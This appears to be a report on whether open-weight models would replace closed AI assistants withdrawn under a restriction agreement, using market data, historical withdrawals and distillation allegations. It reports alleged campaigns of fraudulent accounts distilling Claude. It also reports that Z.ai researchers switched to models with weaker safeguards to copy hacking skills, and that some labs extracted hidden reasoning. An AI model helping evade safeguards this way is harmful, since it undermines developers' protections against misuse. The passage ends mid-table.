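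None of these estimates covers persuasion, or how a model treats a lonely or distressed user over many conversations. These matter most to people who want to end mass use. A lag on mathematics is poor evidence about them in either direction, since a model can flatter someone without being good at mathematics. The Arena result suggests a lag of a couple of months at most for short everyday conversation, while the evidence on long documents and professional work points to a longer one. People's choices would also depend on price and habit.

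### Models that run on personal hardware

Almost all the estimates so far concern the largest open models, which need a data centre. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. At half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, it can hold at most 64 billion parameters, or about 2% of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Someone with this card has to use a much smaller model.

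In August 2025, Epoch AI measured the lag for open models that run on personal hardware. It found that one RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarizes the lag as a year or less on four measures: two tests of knowledge and reasoning, the Artificial Analysis index, and user votes on Arena (then called LMArena). Epoch thinks the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The 6-to-12-month lag is within the range of 5 to 22 months that Epoch had earlier estimated for open models of any size.

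A year later, large open models were still well ahead of small ones. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best open model trailed the closed leader by 3 points on the Artificial Analysis index. The best open model that fits on a single server trailed by 10 points, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor trailed by 23. Mozilla does not convert these gaps into months, but closed models gained about 9 points in the three months between GPT-5.4 and Fable 5. At that rate, 23 points would be a lag of about eight months. Closed models probably gained more slowly before that, which would make the lag longer.

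Most people don't own a GPU nearly as powerful as an RTX 5090, and a model small enough for an ordinary laptop would trail further behind closed models. If governments made hosts stop serving the largest open models, most people who still wanted an open-weight assistant would face the lag on personal hardware.

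## How much demand open models can take over

Test scores don't measure how many people would accept an open-weight model in place of an assistant they had lost. Some people might happily use a model eight months behind the best, while others would give up if the new service required a credit card. Records of which models people already choose, and cases where a company or government withdrew an assistant, are better evidence. Both help test the critics' prediction of high leakage.

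### Role-play and companion chat

Some people write stories with a model, play text adventures, or talk for months with an invented friend or lover. Closed developers' assistants already refuse some sexual and violent scenes, so role-players have lost a small part of the access that an agreement would take from everyone.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the OpenRouter marketplace, focusing on the 13 months to November 2025. They had records of each request, including the model, time, number of tokens and customer's billing country, but did not see the text.

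Aubakirova and colleagues studied what people were asking for using labels that OpenRouter produces from a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses. The sample comes from customers who let OpenRouter analyse their requests in return for a discount. Google's text classifier reads up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and assigns a topic, and the researchers grouped these topics into broader categories. Their role-play category covers role-playing games, adult content and creative dialogue. The labels go back only to May 2025.

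All five researchers have a stake in the results. Three work for OpenRouter and two for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. OpenRouter takes a fee of about 5.5% when customers buy credit, so it gains when they spread their work over many suppliers' models, as the researchers recommend. This is more likely to have affected their interpretation than the token counts.

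In the study's data, role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, and programming another 15% to 20%. Nearly 60% of role-play tokens fell under role-playing games, while writers' resources and adult content took about 15% each. The labels do not separate companionship from other role-play, so nobody can tell from these data how many users were lonely people talking to an invented partner.

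Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected OpenRouter's published figures independently and put role-play at about 15% of all tokens. The other estimate implies a share of about 27%. If open models handled 30% of tokens and 52% of that was role-play, their role-play alone came to about 16% of all tokens, and closed models handled another 42% of the category. The samples and periods differ, so the true share could be either figure or something in between.

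In May 2025 closed models handled about 70% of role-play tokens, open models from outside China 22%, and Chinese open models 8%. By late 2025 the closed share had fallen to 42%, while open models from outside China had risen to 43%. Aubakirova and colleagues think role-players like open models because they have looser content filters and are easier to adapt to a character.

That explanation is plausible, but the data do not establish it. Closed developers were already filtering role-play in May, when they had 70% of it, so filtering alone cannot explain the change. A proper test would compare one developer's role-play traffic before and after a known date on which it tightened its rules. Open models also improved during those months, and they were cheap. Some role-play comes through apps that choose the model for their users, so one app switching models to save money could move many tokens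 without any user deciding to switch.

The figures are also shares, so closed models handled more role-play at 42% than before if total role-play grew by more than two-thirds between May and the end of the year. OpenRouter's total traffic grew about fourteenfold in the year to January 2026, so role-play quite likely passed that two-thirds threshold. Open models may have gained mostly new role-play and taken little from closed ones.

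Demirer and colleagues do show that many role-players find open models good enough. They report that role-play runs mostly on models well below the frontier, so a lag of several months would matter little to these users. Leakage for role-play would probably be high, since open models already serve much of that demand. An agreement would probably disappoint people who support it because they dislike others forming attachments to machines.

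### General use on OpenRouter

Critics expect ordinary use to shift in the same way. Their best evidence is Taboga's weekly estimates for OpenRouter, which start when DeepSeek released R1. The fourth column below is the difference between the second and third.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (trillions) | Everything else (trillions) | Share of the four companies' closed models |
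|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

In the first half of 2026 the four companies' share fell by almost two-thirds, yet the number of tokens they handled nearly tripled. Over the whole 18 months, use of their models grew about fortyfold, while use of all other models grew more than 200-fold.

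If the four companies had kept their 62% share, they would have handled about 36 trillion tokens in the July week, 23 trillion more than they did. Some of that difference may be work that customers moved to open models, which would support the critics. But some may be work that customers took on only because tokens had become so cheap, such as having an agent reread every file in a project overnight. That work is weak evidence of what customers would do if a favourite model disappeared, and three weekly totals can't show how much of the difference it accounts for.

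Open models probably account for most of the "everything else" column. In a mid-2026 snapshot, Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist who blogs about the software business, attributed 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify to open-weight models and the rest to closed models.

Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. They attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, and xAI offered some of its models free for a time. A generous offer from a closed developer can evidently win customers back within months, so the 23% closed share in July 2026 may not last.

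OpenRouter's customers change models readily. The ten models that led the marketplace in December 2025 had about 30% of its traffic in September and none in February, before any of them had been released. But most customers do not spread their work widely. Demirer and colleagues report that more than half of firms use a single model in any given month, and that most of those using several send over 90% of their tokens to one. They interpret this as firms trying out alternatives and then settling. A firm that settled on a closed model and then lost it would have to try out alternatives again, though it would already know how.

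Token counts are also a poor measure of the use an agreement would restrict. Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year, and requests involving code often exceed 20,000 input tokens. A programmer's agent can use more tokens in an afternoon than a person chatting about recipes uses in a year. Since the signatories could keep selling coding systems, the users behind much of the traffic in Taboga's table would have no reason to switch.

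Models use different numbers of tokens for the same work, which further distorts the counts. Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens in a standard set of tests, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. A job that moved from a typical model to K3 could therefore double its output tokens, so leakage measured in tokens could exceed 100%.

### Why users paid more for closed models

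In 2025 most OpenRouter customers preferred closed models even when switching would have saved them money. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected daily prices and token counts from May to September 2025 and matched them with benchmark scores. Closed models handled about 80% of tokens and earned about 96% of revenue. Open models cost about a sixth as much on average, weighted by use, and scored about 90% as high on the GPQA science test. In the summer months closed models averaged $1.86 per million tokens, about eight times the $0.23 average for open models.

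Customers often paid more for models that scored lower. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75% to 67% on GPQA and by 52% to 46% on a coding test. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more, although it cost about ten times as much.

To measure this preference across the market, Nagle and Yue fitted an equation to models' use in July 2025:

log(tokens) = β₁ × log(price) + β₂ × (benchmark scores) + β₃ × (open or closed) + error.

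The estimate of β₃ shows how much less use an open model received than a closed one with the same price and benchmark scores. It ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1, depending on which benchmarks the equation included. Since the equation uses natural logarithms, −1.0 means that an open model received e^(−1.0), or 37%, of the use of its closed equivalent, and −2.1 means 12%. Nagle and Yue stress that this is a correlation. The equation leaves out a model's reputation, reliability and safety record, which all affect its use. The estimates also lost statistical significance in some versions of the equation, though they stayed negative.

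People disagree about what customers get for the premium. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Nagle said that most organisations don't need to pay six times as much for such a small improvement. He is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. Taboga thinks customers are paying for reliability and compatibility with their existing systems, and to avoid the trouble of switching. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that their data cannot show which view is right.

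The premium that customers pay for closed models is weak evidence that leakage would be low under an agreement. Customers who won't switch to an open model to save 80% of the cost might still switch if the alternative were going without. A customer who pays $1.86 for a million tokens must value the work at no less than $1.86. If an open model does the same work for $0.23, going without makes sense only if the open model's version is worth less than $0.23, or about an eighth of the old price. Few jobs lose that much value because a model scores 10% lower on a test.

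Switching has drawbacks, and a bank whose lawyers forbid an unfamiliar supplier cannot benefit from its low price. But Nagle and Yue's figures point to high leakage for most software developers. Some have switched without being forced to. Taboga cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Aubakirova and colleagues compared models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Better models usually cost more, however, so this comparison mixes the effect of price with the effect of quality. Demirer and colleagues looked at day-to-day differences in what hosts charged for the same model and found that a 10% lower price went with slightly more than 10% extra use. This shows that customers will switch suppliers of the same model for a lower price, but leakage depends on how many would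 accept a different model, which the study doesn't show.

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market in which companies buy model use by the token. Its customers chose a service designed for trying different models, so they are probably more willing to use open ones than other companies are. Nagle and Yue also left out chatbot subscriptions, which most people who pay for an assistant use.

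### What published weights leave out

Taboga argues that customers buy a service, of which the weights are only one part. He lists five things that surround them:

- software that assembles each prompt, keeps track of the conversation and copes with errors, which developers call a harness
- tools that the model can operate, such as a web browser or a program that runs code
- search systems that find current or private information
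- the processors and networks that produce answers quickly
- promises about security, privacy, reliability and support

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether tomorrow's rail strike will affect the 8:15 to Lyon. The model's weights contain only what it learned before training ended. Someone who downloads them doesn't get the service needed to answer the question, which has to recognise the need for fresh information, search an up-to-date web index, find the railway's announcement, add it to the prompt and return an answer within a few seconds.

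Some of these parts are easier to replace than others. Free software already provides basic harnesses and tools, and a host can pay a search company for results. Amazon can offer businesses the same kind of contract for an open model as for its other cloud services. A small, unfamiliar host needs longer to earn customers' trust. Taboga mentions a 2026 case in which an earlier version of Kimi disclosed one user's résumé to someone else, and he notes that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence. A host in the customer's own country can keep the data away from the model's developer, but it cannot rule out flaws in the model.

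Serving capacity is the hardest part to build quickly. Moonshot paused new Kimi K3 subscriptions within days of the launch because demand had outgrown its processors. K3 was also slow, producing about 33 tokens a second compared with 73 for Claude Fable 5. If ChatGPT were withdrawn, the rush of customers would be far larger, and in the first weeks many of them might find every good alternative full or very slow.

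In the K3 episode, other hosts probably could not take the overflow because Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so the episode does not show that open-weight models as a whole lack capacity. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can share the load. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 suppliers on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, and most of the newcomers served open models.

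ChatGPT's traffic gives a rough idea of how much capacity consumers would need. Its users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers and academic economists. If each message used 3,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation that the model has to reread, that would be 54 trillion tokens a week. The 3,000 is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since the average OpenRouter request took about 5,400 tokens by late 2025 and programming requests were much longer than the rest. Hosts could not have absorbed that load in mid-2025. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which hosts models for businesses, processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of that year, or less than 8 trillion a week. By July 2026 OpenRouter alone was handling 58 trillion tokens a week, so the same load would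 look large but no longer impossible, though ChatGPT may also have grown a great deal.

Many of the processors that serve closed assistants today belong to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and any the signatories no longer needed could serve open models. The signatories would keep some for their technical systems, and Google might be reluctant to rent capacity to companies offering replacements for its own assistant. Limited capacity would therefore reduce leakage for some months after an agreement, but less as time went on.

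Taboga compares the situation with open-source software in the 1990s. Free programs did not put companies that sold software out of business, partly because few customers had the staff to install and maintain the free versions themselves. Other firms began to package and support them, and some of the companies that had feared open source, including Microsoft, later sold services built on it. If the same happened with open models, another company would sell the customers of a withdrawn assistant a finished product, and they would not need to learn anything about weights. Leakage would then depend largely on how quickly that product appeared and how well it reached them.

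### Developers on a marketplace and people in an app

OpenRouter's developers can switch models more easily than people who use ChatGPT's own app, and the two groups also want very different things.

Chatterji and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans, so that no person read them. By July 2025, about 700 million people were using the app each week. Nearly four-fifths of messages were requests for practical guidance, information, or help with writing. The share of messages unrelated to paid work grew from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

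| Use | Share of ChatGPT messages, consumer plans | Share of OpenRouter tokens, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4.2% | about 50% |
| Role-play and games | 0.4% | about 15%, or up to 27% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | no separate figure |

The columns count different things and define role-play differently, so only the broad contrast is reliable. OpenAI also has an interest in presenting ChatGPT as a practical helper, but Anthropic reported a similar result in 2025, with companionship and role-play together making up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude. So the evidence that open models can take over role-play concerns a very small part of what consumers do in the leading apps.

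At 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week, the 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection come to about 340 million. Many of the people who send them probably opened the app for other reasons, such as fixing a spreadsheet or planning a holiday, and might not look for a specialist companion app if ChatGPT went away. An agreement to end mass use would have its best chance with these people, because role-players who already use open models are harder to reach.

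Most consumer requests don't need a frontier model. An open-weight model from a year ago can turn rough notes into a polite email, and Demirer and colleagues found that even on OpenRouter most tokens go to models well below the best available. Few consumers would therefore decide against switching because open models aren't capable enough. More would be put off by the trouble of finding a host, and some could get what they need without an assistant. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg can use a search engine. Someone who relies on an assistant to write in a second language has no equally easy fallback and would look harder for a replacement.

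Leakage among consumers is therefore likely to vary by task, and people looking for information are the most likely to do without an assistant. Leakage would also depend heavily on whether the agreement let search engines keep their AI-written answers. If it did, many of these people would keep using a closed model without noticing any change.

### When an assistant has disappeared before

No company has withdrawn a leading general-purpose assistant from everyone, but orders have removed features from several assistants or cut off some of their users. Because other assistants remained available in each case, users could switch more easily, and it is harder to tell how many would have gone without an assistant if they had no alternative.

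The clearest case of users moving from a closed model to open ones came in 2021, when some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, left for a new rival, NovelAI. In April, after OpenAI found that some players were producing sexual stories about children, the game's maker, Latitude, introduced a filter. The filter also blocked innocent stories, and players learned that staff might read their private ones. NovelAI opened that June, using adapted versions of open-weight models from the volunteer research group EleutherAI. These models had a few billion parameters each, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. NovelAI's customers accepted much lower quality in exchange for privacy and looser rules. But they were unusually committed players, and they could not move until a new company had built the service.

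In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from its companion app Replika for all users, after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Many users said it felt like losing a partner, and some recommended rival apps to each other. In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. Outsiders could not see how many customers left or where they went. The reversal supports the critics' view that a company under pressure from its own users will find it hard to keep a restriction.

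The same Italian authority also prompted the nearest thing to a controlled experiment. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy from the start of April 2023 and restored it four weeks later. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around national blocks during this period, and many had apparently regained access to ChatGPT, which was still running elsewhere. Under a restriction agreement there would be no ChatGPT running elsewhere, so the recovery is better evidence of programmers' determination than of demand for open models, which were much weaker then. The study also did not cover Italians who used ChatGPT for letters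 or homework, who may have waited for it to return.

Companies selling to developers respond quickly to a gap in the market. In June 2024 OpenAI warned users in China, where it had never officially offered its service, that it would block their access from July 9. Within days Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were offering free tokens and help with switching to their models, some open-weight and some closed. Rivals outside an agreement would no doubt do the same for business customers, and they would have weeks or months of public negotiations in which to prepare.

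OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o suggests that most consumers accept whatever model an app gives them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who were attached to 4o's warmer manner protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. By the time OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing 4o each day. That was still many people, and some of them were distressed. But the rest had accepted a different model in the same app, and consumers might also accept an open-weight model behind a phone's assistant button.

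Character.AI has come closest to doing what an agreement to end mass use would require. In October 2025 the company, whose users talk with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for people under 18 by late November. It would keep the rest of the product and offer them tools for making videos and stories instead. To learn the effect, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers for months and ask whether they moved to another chatbot, lied about their age or found something else to do. Character.AI's own data would not be enough, because researchers could not use it to distinguish teenagers who left for a rival from those who gave up chatbots.

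The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a poor natural test of leakage from the most capable closed models. Anthropic had released the model only three days before the Commerce Department's order, so few customers had come to depend on it. They could go back to Opus 4.8 and had no need to consider open models. Whether any did is impossible to tell from Taboga's figures, which have a gap between January and late July.

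## Whether open models would keep improving if closed developers stopped

If closed developers stopped, open-weight models might keep improving and, three years later, be better than the assistants that were withheld. They might also hardly improve, because their developers could no longer learn from closed developers. The lags measured so far between open and closed models can't show which is more likely, because closed developers kept releasing stronger models throughout the period analysts studied.

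Open developers may advance through their own research, data and computing power, in which case they would match the withdrawn assistants within the current lag after an agreement and then pass them. Or they may advance mainly by copying the leaders, in which case they would slow down when the leaders stopped. Suppose again that closed models gain 12 points a year on some test and open models trail them by 6. If open developers were independent of the leaders, they would draw level in six months and be 18 points ahead of the withdrawn assistants after two years. If they were wholly dependent, they would draw level and then stop improving. If a third of their progress depended on the leaders, they would continue at 8 points a year and be 10 points ahead after two years.

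Even open developers that rely on closed assistants would probably catch up, because they have already saved millions of answers from the assistants that the signatories would withdraw. People mostly disagree about what would happen after that.

### The distillation allegations

Companies routinely distil their own models by training smaller, cheaper ones on the outputs. Secretly distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

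In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. All three targeted Claude's coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax would have had no reason to switch so quickly if it only wanted a large amount of well-written text. None of the three had responded when TechInformed covered the accusations.

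Anthropic's later figures are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
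| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, a sixth developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax resold access to American models to collect users' exchanges with them.

These totals are small compared with the text used to train a model. Cloutier and colleagues report that Alibaba trained an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, on 18 trillion tokens. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 0.3 trillion tokens, less than 2% of that. Distillation therefore can't have supplied most of what Qwen models know. It could still matter a great deal, because the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason and use tools, need far less data. Anthropic found in its experiments that distillation brought significant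 gains from fewer exchanges than these developers collected. Models also improved on subjects that the copied exchanges barely mentioned, since better reasoning helps with almost everything.

Outsiders can't check the figures because Anthropic holds the account records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* notes that rivals trained this way could undercut the company as it prepares to go public. Moonshot declined to comment for that article, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond. However, three US security agencies had published a similar accusation two days before Anthropic's report. The Chinese government said the agencies' accusation had no factual or legal basis, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*.

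### What Kimi K3 owes to Claude

The copying is harder to connect with a particular model. When the White House accused Moonshot in July of distilling Fable 5, Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. He was counting from July 1, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The joke does little to rebut the accusation, because Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on June 9, and a developer can add distilled data in the last weeks of training, when most of the model already exists.

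Anthropic's September report also doesn't support the White House's claim about Fable. It describes Moonshot copying mainly from the older Opus models. The only attempt to copy Fable that it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up.

The Insider's Russian-language article *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. Training on Claude's answers would produce that result, but training on ordinary web pages might too, since people post many conversations with Claude.

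Moonshot credits K3's gains to its architecture, but Taboga notes that the company has neither confirmed nor denied training the model on data of this kind. Even if it did, most of K3's performance could still come from Moonshot's own work.

China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the accusation on July 27, arguing that the Chinese and American models had come out very close together and that Chinese models already led in some skills. It also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes in its introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* that the ministry denied the practice while calling it widespread in both countries.

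Some of the experts Shen quotes objected that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. That is a reason not to call distillation theft, but it isn't evidence of how much K3 gained from it.

### Copied ideas and the case for slowing down alone

A developer can also follow the leaders without using their outputs. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed company makes a research advance, uses it to train a model and pulls ahead. Other companies then work out what it did and repeat it.

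OpenAI's o1-preview began one such cycle in September 2024 by showing how much a model improved when it worked through problems at length before answering. The main laboratories were already publishing research on the idea. DeepSeek matched much of the gain with R1 four months later, although OpenAI didn't show users o1's full reasoning. Taboga cites a peer-reviewed estimate of about $294,000 for the computing in R1's reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good answers to practice problems. That excludes the base model, which cost far more. Once OpenAI had shown that the method worked, a company with a strong base model could repeat it fairly cheaply.

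*America First* uses this dependence to argue that the United States could slow AI progress alone. Many people think that a slowdown needs a treaty, because China would otherwise overtake the United States. Some of them also say that Chinese developers advance by copying American models. If so, China couldn't take the lead when American developers slowed down, because its developers would have nothing new to copy. American companies could then release models to the public more slowly, and open models elsewhere would improve more slowly too. *America First* acknowledges that the evidence so far is mostly a few interesting tweets.

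The argument holds only if every serious follower depends on the leaders. If even one could advance alone, American companies would lose some of their lead and there would be no global slowdown. An agreement to withhold assistants would be a weaker test of the idea than a general slowdown, because the signatories could keep releasing better technical models.

### Signs that open developers can advance alone

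Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models and promotes them, has moved towards the independent view. In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that constant distillation of the best closed models probably explained a large portion of the catching up. He expected distillation to matter less as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, because a model then learns from its own attempts. In July he concluded in his newsletter, Interconnects, that distillation had contributed only a fairly small amount, if anything, to K3. Anthropic published its figure of 23 million exchanges two months later, so he might now put the share higher.

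His case rests partly on K3's design. Moonshot changed how the model passes information along a text and between its layers, and K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Moonshot says these changes, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier, meaning that K2's design would have needed about 2.5 times the computing power to reach the same capability. Nobody outside the company has checked this figure, and the better data could include distilled data.

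At least one of the design changes can be traced through published research. Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot described in an earlier paper, resembles Gated DeltaNet, which researchers introduced in late 2024 and based on earlier academic work. By mid-2026, Alibaba had used a related design in its newest Qwen models, and Lambert had used one in an American open model. The idea reached the largest open models without going through OpenAI or Anthropic, and an agreement between those companies wouldn't stop other ideas from spreading the same way.

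Chinese laboratories also build on one another's published work, and Lambert thinks this could make them the most likely source of a breakthrough in open models. American companies share much less, mostly through private conversations between employees. If the leading closed developers stopped, developers who share their methods could still learn from one another.

But even independent developers might slow down after passing the withdrawn assistants. Lambert suggests in Interconnects that Chinese companies have needed less money partly because catching up is cheaper than inventing. Followers can learn from the leaders' few successful experiments without paying for the failed ones. With no leaders ahead of them, open developers would have to pay for the failed experiments themselves.

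### Why imitation fails on long tasks

Taboga gives a mathematical reason to think that a developer can't fully match a better model by copying its answers. A model trained to imitate a better one learns only from the situations the better model gets into. When the weaker model makes a mistake, it ends up in a situation its training never covered and is likely to make more mistakes.

Suppose the imitator has a small probability ε of departing from the better model's path at each step, and that the steps are independent. It gets through one step safely with probability 1 − ε and through T steps with probability (1 − ε)^T. The probability of at least one departure is therefore

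1 − (1 − ε)^T.

If ε is 1%, this comes to 9.6% over 10 steps, 63% over 100 steps and more than 99% over 500. An imitator that looks almost perfect on short questions could therefore fail most long tasks. When εT is small, the formula is close to εT, so a developer has to halve the error rate to double the length of task the model can complete with the same reliability.

Reinforcement learning helps because the model practises on the situations it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. If it learned to correct nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected one in 100 steps would fall from 63% to 9.5%. Imitation teaches a model the better model's answers, but not how to recover from its own mistakes.

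Open models trailed further on simulated network attacks, which take many steps, than on short hacking tasks, which fits this account. But open models may do worse on long tasks simply because their developers have less computing power for reinforcement learning.

Taboga adds that closed developers can hide a model's reasoning and show users only the conclusion or a summary, which leaves less to copy. Anthropic does this, but reports that several laboratories still extracted some of the full reasoning.

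An open developer needs to do its own reinforcement learning, but closed models can help with that. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, producing grades that can serve as rewards, and that some developers use closed models to generate practice tasks. After an agreement, open developers could use their own models or a closed coding model for that work. Taboga calls the value of distillation an open empirical question.

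### Evidence that could separate the two hypotheses

*America First* proposes measuring what share of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. The most direct way would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the two versions. Only a few companies could afford that for a model as large as K3, and they have little reason to publish the results. University researchers could do it with small models, though the share might differ for large ones.

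Anthropic strengthened its detection of distillation when it launched Fable 5, and made its models' reasoning harder to extract with Fable 5.1 in September. If open developers depend heavily on Claude, the models they train after those changes should improve more slowly. This would be an indirect test of whether open models can improve without closed ones. November's US limits on overseas computing power could also slow those models, so analysts would have to separate the two effects.

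Anthropic's most restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, allow a cleaner comparison because the general public can't use them and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil them. Developers who depend on distillation should find them much harder to match than models on public sale. Matching them in hacking would be especially strong evidence of independence, because Fable 5, the public relative of Mythos, has strong safeguards against hacking. The forecast that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's general level in March 2027 assumes that their trend continues, so a long delay after that date would suggest dependence.

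Z.ai's conduct before it released GLM-5.3 is some evidence that open models depend on closed ones for hacking skills. Anthropic says that Z.ai's researchers tried to distil Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It says they then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards weaker. GLM-5.3 became the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. The researchers evidently expected the copying to help, but nobody outside the company knows how much it did.

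### What an agreement would leave to copy

Open developers have mostly been copying technical skills, namely coding, data analysis, tool use and logical reasoning. Signatories to a restriction agreement could still sell systems with all of these skills. If Anthropic is right that copied reasoning improves a model across subjects, an open developer could build a better general assistant by distilling a coding system.

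Open developers would find it harder to copy conversational style from such a system. But they could learn it from their own users, and they would have many more of them. The last closed assistants would also have left behind many saved conversations.

Ideas would also keep spreading. Cloutier and colleagues say the agent era began with Opus 4.5 and attribute Anthropic's success in it to Claude Code, a programming product that an agreement would probably allow. Later advances of that sort would still appear in public, and open developers could reproduce them as they have before.

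The signatories could leave outsiders less to copy by building narrower systems. Outsiders could copy proofs from a system trained only on mathematics, like Hubinger's STEM AI, but would learn very little from it about how to answer a worried parent. The signatories could also sell technical systems only to customers whose identity they had checked, much as Anthropic restricts Mythos. Either choice would further reduce their revenue, which would already have fallen when they gave up assistants.

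That loss of revenue could slow the leaders. In Interconnects, Lambert agrees with Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, that strong open models slow frontier research by cutting closed companies' profits and making investors less willing to fund them. An agreement would cut revenue more suddenly. If open developers depend on the leaders' discoveries, they would eventually have fewer to copy, although research already under way would probably continue for a year or more.

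### Why companies publish weights

Open developers would also have to keep choosing to publish. Lambert thinks that most Chinese laboratories, like OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly aim to build the most capable models they can. He explains in Interconnects that they turned to open weights to get the users, attention and feedback they needed, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area.

Other companies sell something that a free model makes more useful. Taboga takes from open-source software the principle that a company controlling distribution, infrastructure or customer relationships gains when complementary products become cheap. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, some with training data and recipes, and sells the processors that run them. Amazon earns money by hosting Ergo.

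Share prices after K3's announcement are consistent with this. Between July 15 and July 17, Z.ai's shares fell 35.1% and MiniMax's fell 17.1%, while Alibaba's fell 0.7%, Tencent's fell 1.3% and Xiaomi's rose 3.9%. All five companies publish open-weight models, but Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also have large businesses selling other things. Taboga warns that the figures are unadjusted and that other news was moving markets that week.

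Companies can also publish models to weaken rivals. A company that is behind gives up little by releasing a model few people would have paid for, and the release limits what the leaders can charge. This motive would mostly disappear for assistants once the leaders left that market, but it would remain for coding and other technical work.

Chinese companies also have a political reason to keep releasing open models. In July President Xi Jinping committed the country's AI industry to open source and global diffusion. Lambert knew of no earlier public comment on open-source AI by a senior leader. He expects China to seek wide adoption first and profits later, as it did with cars and solar panels. An agreement among American companies to withhold their assistants might lead China to seek profits sooner.

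### What they would do without closed rivals

In this example, which uses invented figures, a start-up can either keep its assistant closed or publish the weights and earn money as one of many hosts. The whole market buys 100 million tokens, and each cell shows how many tokens the start-up sells and its profit on them.

| Market | Model kept closed | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Leading closed assistants still on sale | 2 million at $1 per million = $2 | 5 million at $0.50 per million = $2.50 |
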